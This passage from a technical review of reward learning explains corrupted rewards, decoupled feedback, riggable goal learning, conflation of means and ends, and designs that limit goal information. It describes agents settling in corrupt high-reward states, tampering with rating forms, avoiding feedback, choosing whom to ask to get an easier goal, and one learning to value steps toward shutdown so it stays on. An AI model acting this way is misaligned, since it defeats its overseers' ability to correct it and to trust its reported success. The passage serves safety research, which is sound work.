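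Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, because if every corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that no amount of intelligence or experience can replace an assumption about the errors. The remaining problem is to find an assumption that is plausible and strong enough to help.

### Why treating reward as evidence may not help

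One obvious assumption is that errors are rare. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, and that the designers may have made some other states safe, such as the laboratory where they have checked the equipment. They call the remaining states risky. To make the agent's task easier, they also assume that it can reach any state from any other, can stay where it is, and has many good states to choose from (for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more).

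Under these conditions they compare two Bayesian agents, one that maximises its observed reward and one that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. One might expect the second to do much better, but both can end up with an average regret per step of

$$1-\frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|},$$

where $|S^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. With ten such states that is 0.9, and with a thousand it is 0.999, when the maximum is 1.

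Two corrupt states are enough to produce this result. Suppose an agent has visited ten risky states, observed rewards from 0.1 to 1.0, and concluded that state 10 is probably the best. Its observations fit both of these worlds:

| State | Observed reward | True reward if no state is corrupt | True reward if states 1 and 10 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
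| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The agent settles in state 10. If the last column is correct, it collects 0.1 per step, while an agent that knew the true rewards would collect 1.0 per step in state 1. More suspicion doesn't solve the problem. An agent that distrusts perfect scores might settle in state 9 instead, but in another possible world state 9 is the corrupt one. The same argument applies to any agent that ends up preferring one state, as Bayesian agents do for almost all starting beliefs.

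The theorem concerns the worst case, and the agent's choice may still be sensible. If it gives the last column a probability of 1% and the no-corruption column 99%, it expects 0.991 per step in state 10 and only 0.109 in state 1. A designer who believed that errors fell on states at random could reasonably accept that risk. But Everitt and colleagues point out that in the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states were exactly the ones the agent preferred. This is what one would expect of an agent that searches for high rewards, because it will find the errors that raise the reward and pass over those that lower it. (One way to limit the damage is to have the agent choose at random among many high-reward states, a method called quantilisation.)

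The agent in state 10 also cannot discover its mistake, because it receives information about the value of state 10 only in state 10, where the sensor is faulty.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues therefore considered decoupled feedback, which is information about one state that the agent can receive while in another. While the robot is in the kitchen, for example, a person there could tell it that standing in the shower is worthless. In the formal version, an agent in state $s$ receives a judgement $\hat R_s(s')$ of a randomly chosen state $s'$. The judgement may be blank, because the agent can't necessarily learn about every state from its current one. Ordinary reward is the special case in which all judgements are blank except the one about the current state.

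Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. There are four possibilities for the pair of true rewards: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). With decoupled feedback, suppose the agent receives the same judgements in both states, that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. With ordinary reward, it would learn in state 1 only that state 1 is worth 0, and in state 2 only that state 2 is worth 1. For each possibility, one can count how many states would have to be corrupt to explain what the agent observed:

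| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states needed, ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 |

With decoupled feedback, the agent was told in both states that state 2 is worth 1. If the true rewards were (0,0), both states would have to be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. With ordinary reward, only state 2 would have to be corrupt, so (0,0) remains possible. Decoupled feedback therefore leaves only (0,1), while ordinary reward rules out only (1,0) and leaves the agent unsure about both states.

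The general theorem gives two conditions, and each state has to meet at least one of them:

- the agent can receive a judgement of it in some safe state; or
- the agent can receive judgements of it in more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that can be corrupt.

The agent can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time. One judgement is enough if it comes from a safe state. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote. If at most 3 states are corrupt and the agent has judgements from 7, at least 4 are correct and agree with each other, so they form a majority. With only 6 judgements, 3 corrupt ones could agree on the same wrong value and produce a tie. When the agent can learn the true reward in this way, the average regret of the agent that treats its reward as evidence also falls to zero over time, whereas this kind of agent failed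 without decoupled feedback.

"Finite" may be very long. The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has collected every available judgement in every state, which takes at most

$$4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3$$

steps on average, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, and $D$ the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. With 10 states, 4 actions and $D=5$, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that planned its route would be much quicker, but the proof also requires that no mistake is irreversible, since the agent must always be able to get back.

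This theorem seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues' argument that no observation can refute the proximal reading. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1.0 in the state with the paper in front of the camera, but in three other states people tell it that the first state is worth only 0.4. If the true reward were 1.0, all three of the other states would be corrupt. An agent that knows at most one state can be corrupt must therefore conclude that the true reward is 0.4 and reject the idea that the goal is the number the camera sees.

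The agent can do so because of the assumption about $q$, which it held before it looked at any evidence. That assumption presupposes that the judgements describe a true reward belonging to states of the world, and that most of them are right. Without it, the agent could still adopt a proximal reading and treat people's answers as one more signal to maximise. The theorem is about agents that already interpret their signals as the designers intended and need to find out which are faulty.

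### What each channel lets an agent cross-check

Everitt and colleagues used the two conditions to compare four ways of telling an agent about its goal, and ordinary reward was the worst. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can learn about a state only when it is in that state, so it has one judgement of each state. One is more than $2q$ only if $q$ is zero, so the agent can be sure of the true reward only if none of its risky states is corrupt.

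An agent can also learn about the true reward from human behaviour. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a human and a robot act in the same world and both try to maximise the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. If the human turns left at a junction, for example, whatever lies to the left is probably at least as good as what lies to the right. But an action gives evidence only about states within a few steps, so the robot may see too few informative actions to outweigh misleading evidence from a corrupt state.

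News reports, novels and fairy tales convey which actions and outcomes people approve of. Because stories can describe almost anything and an agent can read or hear them almost anywhere, it can collect far more than $2q$ judgements of the same situation. Careful evaluation by a human supervisor can meet the other condition, because the agent can return to the laboratory to ask about something it did elsewhere.

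| Channel | What the agent can learn about | How it can cross-check for sensor faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The state it is in | It can't |
| Human actions | States a few steps away | Sometimes, if it sees informative actions in enough states |
| Stories | Any state that someone can describe | By comparing stories it received in many states |
| Careful human evaluation | Any state the supervisor considers | By asking in a safe state |

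The ranking applies to faults in the agent's own senses, and would change if the supervisor were biased or most of the stories were propaganda. Everitt and colleagues expect an agent that uses several channels to be safest. They compare this to how people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

Their example of a robot misled by human actions shows how one faulty state can defeat the inference. There are two states. The robot can take itself and the human to either one with certainty, or it can wait and let the human act. Whenever it waits in state 2, it sees the human try to stay there, and half the time they end up in state 1 anyway. Two explanations fit equally well:

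- The human prefers state 2, and trying to stay there works only half the time.
- The human prefers state 1 and tries to go there, which works half the time. State 2 is corrupt, and makes the robot mistake this action for an attempt to stay.

The human's actions have no effect in state 1, so they reveal no preference there, and the robot has nothing to compare with what it saw in state 2. If the robot thinks corruption is less likely than no corruption, it adopts the first explanation and keeps itself and the human in state 2 from then on. If the second explanation is true, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

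Some AI safety researchers had argued that such robots are immune to corrupt rewards because a robot that uses human actions only as evidence has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. The robot in the example doesn't try to corrupt its evidence, but it still goes wrong because it can't tell a misperception from a preference. Everitt and colleagues add that misleading this robot took a much more elaborate construction than misleading one that learns from rewards, so it may be less vulnerable in practice.

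Errors can also come from the human. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each turns out, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40%, and the person remembers half of all bad meals as good ones. The person will believe the figures are 90% and 70%. Someone with a perfect memory, in a town where those were the true figures, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method based on the choices alone can tell these two people apart better than guessing, however many choices it observes. This is the mirror-image argument again, but here the corruption is in the person's memory.

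Their solution is an experiment in which the system deliberately makes the person's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person loses confidence in the option. Someone with confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because they discount bad news more heavily the more confident they already are. If the person is confident enough to begin with, a finite number of failures can distinguish the two cases with any desired reliability. This is the same kind of test as the sheet of paper, except that the system runs it on the person it is meant to help. The test can't expose the bias if the person recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, because forced failures then affect them just as they would an unbiased person.

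### Errors that all the channels share

A majority vote protects the agent only if the errors are in the minority. Everitt and colleagues assume that a fault depends on the state the agent is in, not on the state being judged, which makes sense for a short-circuited sensor. But a supervisor who wrongly believes that a chemical is harmless will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent asks, so the agent could collect a hundred judgements that agree perfectly and are all wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that, without a further assumption, an agent can't distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

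Some shared errors are harmless. In *decoupled approval*, a later version of the idea, the agent takes one action and receives feedback about another, chosen separately. Suppose the action it takes tampers with the rating form and adds 5 to whatever rating comes back. Two actions that deserve 0.2 and 0.7 then get 5.2 and 5.7, so the second is still rated 0.5 higher. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proves that such an agent learns the correct differences between actions as long as the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the feedback is about. The supervisor's mistake about the chemical doesn't cancel in this way, because it raises the ratings of only some actions.

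The agent also has to know how much corruption to expect, and it may be unable to learn this from the data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a simple example in which an expert demonstrates a task. Suppose a certain action appears in 70% of the demonstrations the agent sees. The expert might always choose that action, with faults replacing it in 30% of the demonstrations, or might choose it about 78% of the time, with faults replacing only 10% of the demonstrations with something else. Both cases produce the same data, so more demonstrations won't help the agent tell them apart, even though one expert may be much more worth imitating than the other.

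One might hope to avoid such assumptions by having the agent learn whom to trust at the same time as it learns its goal. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method that does this with several experts, each of whom compares pairs of behaviours. It gives expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and models the probability that this expert prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ as

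$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i-R_j)\big),$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rewards of the two behaviours and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A positive $\alpha_k$ means that the expert tends to be right, a value near zero that the expert is guessing, and a negative one that the expert is reliably wrong, in which case the method reverses the expert's answers and learns from those.

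But changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the product the same, so the data cannot distinguish a case in which most experts are truthful from one in which those same experts are lying and the goal is the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every expert and no assumption about the reward, so that the majority determines the direction. The method found the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, but in none of the runs with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. When they started instead from a large random guess about the reward, the method was right in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority, because early trust went to whichever experts happened to agree with the guess.

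Other assumptions in Everitt and colleagues' model matter more as agents become more capable. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the corruption in each state never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's information about its state can also be corrupt, or if its actions can alter the corruption, as when it surrounds itself with a delusion box like Ring and Orseau's. An agent inside such a box would think it was collecting judgements in many different states, when all of them came from the box.

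### When several sources narrow down the goal

Even perfectly accurate signals can leave the goal uncertain. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data of each type, and when combining two types reduces it.

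A data source can be treated as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would produce. If two rewards produce the same data, data from that source can't distinguish between them. One source is no more ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other does. Two sources are incomparable if each distinguishes some pair that the other doesn't. A theorem shows that combining two incomparable sources is strictly less ambiguous than using either alone.

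Suppose a robot knows that its owner wants either tea or coffee, with or without milk. It can learn which drink the owner wants by seeing which jar they open, and whether they want milk by seeing whether they go to the fridge. Either observation alone leaves two of the four possibilities, while both together leave one. A second camera pointed at the jars would add no information, however clear its picture.

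But many common sources are more like the second camera. Skalse and colleagues found that most of them leave similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same. This is often harmless, because the same behaviour may be best under all the remaining rewards in that environment. They also found that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. In the standard model of human comparisons, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If someone prefers A to B 73% of the time and C to D 95% of the time, the second difference in value is about three times the first. A perfect judge's choices would show only that A is better than B and C is better than D. Inferring the size of the differences depends on having an accurate model of the mistakes. All these results assume that the data come from the process the learning algorithm is designed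 for, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human data seldom do so exactly.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measured how large an error the remaining ambiguity could cause. Their method keeps only the rewards that fit every piece of feedback. In their illustration, six pieces of feedback describe how strongly a person named Alice prefers one way of driving to another. Under the rewards that fit all six, the strength of her preference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. An estimate in the middle, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an algorithm that picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. These bounds hold only if every piece of feedback is true. A single false piece of feedback could rule out the true reward and narrow the range, making the estimate look more certain.

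More feedback of the same kind may not narrow the range of possible rewards at all. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if that environment never reveals some of the differences that matter. Feedback in a house without stairs can't show how much the owner minds the robot using the stairs. Within a single environment, the best type of feedback depends on how much there is. In their example, five demonstrations narrowed the possibilities more than five comparisons, because each demonstration implies that the chosen path beats all the alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons did better, since they can also rank two bad paths.

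Larian and colleagues then wrote an algorithm for a teacher who knows the true reward. The algorithm first picks the environments that reveal the most about the reward, then picks the feedback to give in them. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, and held out 10 of them from the teaching. Agents taught this way had zero regret in the 10 held-out worlds, while agents that received the same amount of feedback spread evenly across environments did worse.

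In the box and camera example, a clear view is one environment and paper in front of the lens is another. An agent that takes feedback as true can use feedback given with the paper in place to tell the two interpretations of the reward apart, provided that the feedback reflects the number on the box and reaches the agent by some route other than the camera.

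## Proofs and proposals about the rule for interpreting feedback

More feedback helps an agent only if the agent interprets it roughly correctly. If its observation model is wrong and it can't revise that model, it may become more certain of the wrong goal with every signal. But if the agent is free to choose its own interpretation, it might choose one that gives it an easier goal.

### How feedback can make an agent certain of the wrong goal

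The tea robot assumes that its owner presses the thumbs-up button 90% of the time after the preferred drink and 30% of the time after the other one. Suppose the robot brings tea every morning, and the owner prefers coffee but politely presses the button after 70% of the teas.

As before, each press triples the robot's odds in favour of tea, while each morning without a press divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7. Ten typical mornings bring seven presses, so even odds become $3^7/7^3$, or about 6.4 to 1 in favour of tea. The error then compounds:

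| Mornings | Presses | Robot's odds in favour of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 14 | 41 to 1 |
| 50 | 35 | 10,500 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 111 million to 1 |

Unlike the jammed button, this one does give some information, since someone who liked the tea would have pressed it more often, but the robot can't use it. It has only two hypotheses, one predicting presses on 90% of mornings and the other on 30%, and 70% fits the 90% hypothesis better. If $f$ is the share of mornings with a press, the robot heads towards certainty about tea whenever

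$$f\ln 3>(1-f)\ln 7,$$

which means whenever $f$ is above about 0.64.

Trying the other drink might correct the robot's mistake. If the owner presses the button after 95% of coffees, a morning with coffee moves the robot towards the truth about five times as fast as a morning with tea moves it away, so a robot that alternated would get the right answer despite its wrong model. A robot that starts with tea and always serves the drink it currently thinks is more likely to be right may never get that answer.

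Letting the robot doubt its model would also help. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the owner is very polite, meaning that the owner presses the button 95% of the time after the preferred drink and 70% of the time after the other. After about 30 mornings of tea, the robot considers "prefers coffee and is very polite" as likely as "prefers tea and is normally polite". After 100 mornings, it considers the first nearly 48,000 times as likely as the second. But this works only because the robot's candidate models included the right one. If they included every conceivable observation model, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply and the robot could learn nothing from the presses.

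### Mistaking means for ends

Alternating the drinks would not help if the owner loved coffee but pressed the button for tea on a doctor's advice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a similar example, in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case her AI assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

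People pursue an instrumental goal as a means to something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. The difference corresponds to that between value and reward in reinforcement learning. The reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. Standing at a bus stop in the rain has a low reward, but it has a high value if the bus is about to take you on holiday.

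A common way to learn a reward function is to show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The learning algorithm assumes that the answer depends only on the rewards within each stretch. But people also think about what would happen next. Marklund and colleagues therefore model a person who judges a stretch by its rewards plus the value $V$ of the state where it ends.

When two stretches start in the same state and move one step, one to state $a$ and the other to state $b$, the starting point adds the same amount to both. The person therefore prefers the move to $a$ with probability $\sigma(V(a)-V(b))$, where $\sigma$ again rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The algorithm fits $\sigma(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))$ to these choices, where $\hat r$ is the reward it is learning. The fit is perfect when $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove that the algorithm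 learns this $\hat r$ from unlimited data, provided that every comparison has this one-step form and that the comparisons link all the states. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

This can be harmful, even though an agent that gets reward for making progress might be expected to still finish the job. Their counterexample has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step of reaching the "means" state, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there for any number of steps or go on to the "end" state, which has a large reward $M$ but sends it back to the waiting state one step later.

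With $M=20$ and $\epsilon=1/15$, the agent waits 15 steps on average, pays 1, collects 20 and starts again. That is 19 points every 17 steps. The means is nearly as valuable as the end because it is one step away from it, while an agent in the waiting state still has a long wait ahead:

| | True reward | Learned reward, if it equals value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
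| End | 20 | 18.9 |
| Average per step, going round the cycle | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| Average per step, staying at the means | −1 | 16.8 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the means and stays there forever, which is the worst it could do under the true reward.

The confusion need not be total. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

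$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V.$$

With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of 0.13 is enough to trap the agent. Their main theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, traps the agent once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. For $\beta=0.01$, the proof works if $M$ is above 90,000 and $\epsilon$ is below 1/300.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be such a neat mixture. They identify two features that make an environment risky: the agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can linger in states with high value but low reward. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. In a 2018 experiment, an agent that learned its reward from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

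They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned its reward from transcripts might value the one-minute exercise for its own sake and repeat it indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming. In another example, people want a system to shut down, and it learns to value the steps leading to shutdown. It then has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

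Alice's assistant could resolve its uncertainty by offering her a healthy ice cream. If she still chooses vegetables, she probably likes them for their own sake. But the assistant has a reason to make the offer only if it considers both explanations, and the standard algorithm considers just one.

### Choosing whom to ask

The polite owner and Alice mislead agents that are not trying to influence what they learn. An agent that pursues its goal while still learning it may have a motive to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the goal that parent recommends. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father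 will say "doctor".

A child who wants as much reward as possible asks the mother. This remains true even if asking her costs one point under either goal:

| Whom the child asks | Score by the banker's goal | Score by the doctor's goal | Goal the child adopts | Reward it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father would have scored one point higher under either goal. The child accepts the certain loss of that point to end up with the goal it prefers to have.

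Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. Averaging the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected reward function after that history. The process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function on average, and *unriggable* if it can't. The child's process is riggable because the child can make the expected reward function the banker's by asking the mother, or the doctor's by asking the father.

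They call a process *uninfluenceable* if the world alone determines which goal is right and the history serves only as evidence about the world. Formally, there must be a fixed distribution $P(R\mid\mu)$ over reward functions $R$ for each possible world $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The same child, with the same habit of obeying whichever parent it asks, can fall into any of three categories depending on what it believes beforehand:

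| The child's belief before asking | Can it steer the expected goal? | Does the world alone settle the goal? | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | No | Yes | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | No | No | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Yes | No | Riggable |

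If the parents answer independently, the child cannot favour banking by choosing which parent to ask, because each is equally likely to recommend it. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's goal still depends on whom it asked.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour, by allowing a large enough set of possible worlds.

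An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it gets reward if the other side wins. The swap leaves the chance of being rewarded for a white victory at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

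### Refusing to ask, and asking for no reason

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small simulated grid. Money for a banker lies one square above the start, and a stethoscope for a doctor lies one square below. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the goal it hears from the first parent it reaches, and until then its goal is an even mixture of the banker and doctor goals. For comparison, another agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it does. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

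| What the robot knows in advance | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, as the answers are independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

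In the first case, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it receives the answer. In the second, it knows just as well what its parents would say, but avoids hearing it. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot, which might hide so that people can't report new messes, would be avoiding feedback in much the same way.

The other agent avoids these problems because its goal depends on what would happen under a policy that it isn't necessarily following. Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable in this way. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write its own. If the instruction refers to a reward that someone wrote an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it was. If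 it refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

Designers using this approach have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This is a problem because people would normally correct their mistakes by changing the process later.

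### Why freedom to choose a channel invites rigging

An agent that can decide which channel to trust is in the same position as the child if its decision determines its goal. Suppose an office robot learns about messes from its camera and from the staff, and believes whichever source it consulted last. It could consult its camera while facing a clean wall and conclude that its job is finished.

Bayesian updating offers some protection. Before bringing tea for the first time, the robot with the 90% and 30% figures thinks a press has a probability of 0.6. A press would raise its belief in tea from 0.5 to 0.75, and no press would lower it to 0.125. On average it expects to believe

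$$0.6\times 0.75+0.4\times 0.125=0.5,$$

which is what it believes already. Even if tea were easier to make, the robot could not plan to convince itself that its owner wanted tea.

This protection depends on the robot using the same figures to predict the button and to interpret it. Suppose it has noticed that its owner presses the button after 70% of teas, but a fixed learning rule still makes it interpret each press by the old figures. It can now predict that bringing tea will raise its belief in tea to

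$$0.7\times 0.75+0.3\times 0.125=0.5625$$

on average. If it plans for whatever goal it will end up with, and tea is easier, it has a reason to bring tea just to shift its own belief. A fixed observation model can therefore make rigging possible as soon as the agent's world-model outgrows it.

Letting the robot update its observation model too solves the problem only if the evidence determines the updates. A robot free to pick any interpretation that fits the evidence could pick the one that made its job easiest, as in the example of the child who picks a parent.

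### Treating no feedback as final

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed that designers should treat every piece of feedback, and every rule for learning from it, as open to revision. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, and the main example is language. Children learn correct usage from people who make mistakes, corrections that are sometimes wrong, and grammatical rules that have exceptions. Nearly everyone learns it even though none of these sources defines it.

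An agent of this kind would treat feedback as evidence of limited strength, which later evidence could outweigh. It could also revise its interpretation of a type of feedback. For example, it might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". The tea robot could replace its 90% and 30% figures in this way.

It would need a rule for replacing them, however, and that rule could also be wrong. Demski describes this regress. Designers who can't write down human values can have the machine learn them, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If they can't do that either, they can have it learn how to learn, and so on. Each step seems to gain something but leaves a new rule to specify.

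Demski's answer is to have one learner handle all the levels and share information between them. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost every level, so an agent shouldn't have to relearn it at each one. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2021) explains that this sharing is essential because people can give explicit feedback about only a few levels. Without it, the agent would stay very unsure about the higher levels, and therefore about how to learn, so it could hardly learn anything.

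Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the proposal in 2021 in the style of academic peer review, and were not persuaded that this stops the regress. They asked what gives the agent feedback on how it applies a principle if it applies the same one at every level. Sharing also assumes that the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information. If a single level examines itself, the outcome depends heavily on its starting beliefs, so two such agents might examine themselves carefully and reach different conclusions. The reviewers still thought the proposal worthwhile as a description of open problems.

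The regress may matter less in practice than in principle. A person who learns that a friend's "fine" means "annoyed" rarely needs a theory of how people learn such things. But an agent that starts with a bad enough rule could misread the feedback meant to correct it, and sharing would then spread the mistake to every level.

### Feedback about reasoning

Part of Demski's proposal is that people should also give feedback on how an agent reaches its conclusions, because ordinary feedback can't refute the proximal reading. In the example of the box and the camera, designers could then tell the agent that explaining reward by the camera's image is the wrong sort of hypothesis, even though it predicts well.

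The simplest version for a Bayesian agent is to strike out the hypothesis, but this generalises badly. Suppose an agent assigns 25% probability to each of four hypotheses: that the reward follows the camera's image, the signal in the wire, the number on the box, or the state of the world that the box measures. If the designers strike out the camera's image, the other three rise to 33% each. The signal in the wire is just as bad, and the agent now considers it more likely. People would have to find and remove every such hypothesis themselves.

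An overseer inside the agent could learn from examples which kinds of hypothesis to reject. But the overseer's own hypotheses could also be faulty, and nobody would be giving feedback on those. Demski therefore wants feedback to apply to the whole process, including the part of the agent that judges the rest. In a comment on *Four Motivations*, Demski explained why this is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis would also include a way of evaluating hypotheses, so new evidence that made some more or less credible would also affect the credibility of the hypotheses they evaluate. Demski wrote that it "seems quite unclear" how this should work.

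Demski tried to build a formal model that uses quantilisation to choose from the best few per cent of a set of options that people consider mostly safe. The version in *Learning Normativity* had no way to reinterpret feedback, and it judged its starting options only by their later consequences. In the revised version, from *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020), people supply a collection of question-answering systems and a method for scoring them. High-scoring systems propose a new collection and a new scoring method, and the cycle repeats until another round changes nothing. The first round takes human feedback literally, so people can always influence the outcome, while later rounds may interpret the same feedback more intelligently.

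Demski doubted that this would be safe. If 1 in 10,000 of the starting options is catastrophic and the system chooses from the best 1%, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 100. If the next round starts from that risk and again chooses from the best 1%, the upper limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. A badly chosen scoring method could also worsen the choices in every later round. In a practical version, where people add feedback as they go, a half-trained system might start ignoring their feedback where it was sure they were wrong.

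Armstrong and colleagues define rigging and influence exactly and prove how they are related. Marklund and colleagues prove what is learned under a particular wrong observation model. Demski's essays list requirements and describe two models. The earlier model fails some of the requirements, and there is no proof that the later one is safe. Demski does not prove that an agent able to revise its interpretation at every level would learn the right goal, or that it would avoid steering its own learning towards an easier goal.

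## Safety algorithms that stop or restrict learning about the goal

Demski wanted an agent that could keep revising everything it had learned about its goal. Other researchers have instead designed agents that eventually stop receiving information about their goal, or receive it only from a source their own actions can't change. These agents would learn nothing about their goal from an experiment with a sheet of paper.

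Cohen describes four such designs in an appendix to *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He calls the approach "asymptotically limited goal-information" because the agent can learn only a limited amount about its goal, however long it runs. One design is the agent that stops seeing its reward. The other three are published algorithms, whose designers were mostly working on other problems, such as how to keep robots from breaking vases. Cohen thinks each of the four might make an otherwise dangerous AI safe, which he says of few other proposals.

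### An agent that stops seeing its reward

In the simplest design, the designers disconnect the reward at some point, and the agent knows this and keeps pursuing the reward it would have received.

Let $D$ be everything the agent has observed by the cut-off at time $T$, and let $R_h(s)$ be the reward that reading $h$ predicts in state $s$. The agent weighs each reading by its probability at the cut-off and picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

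$$\sum_h P(h\mid D)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t>T}R_h(s_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.7 to the distal reading and 0.3 to the proximal reading when the rewards stop. If it then holds up the sheet of paper, the two readings still imply different rewards for doing so, but no reward arrives to show which is right, so the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

This argument assumes that the two readings disagree only about the reward. An agent might work out which number the reward would have followed, without receiving any reward, by finding the engineers' wiring diagram or plugging a new cable into the computer that processes the camera's image. To be safe, the designers would have to dismantle the system that computes the reward and perhaps hide how it worked.

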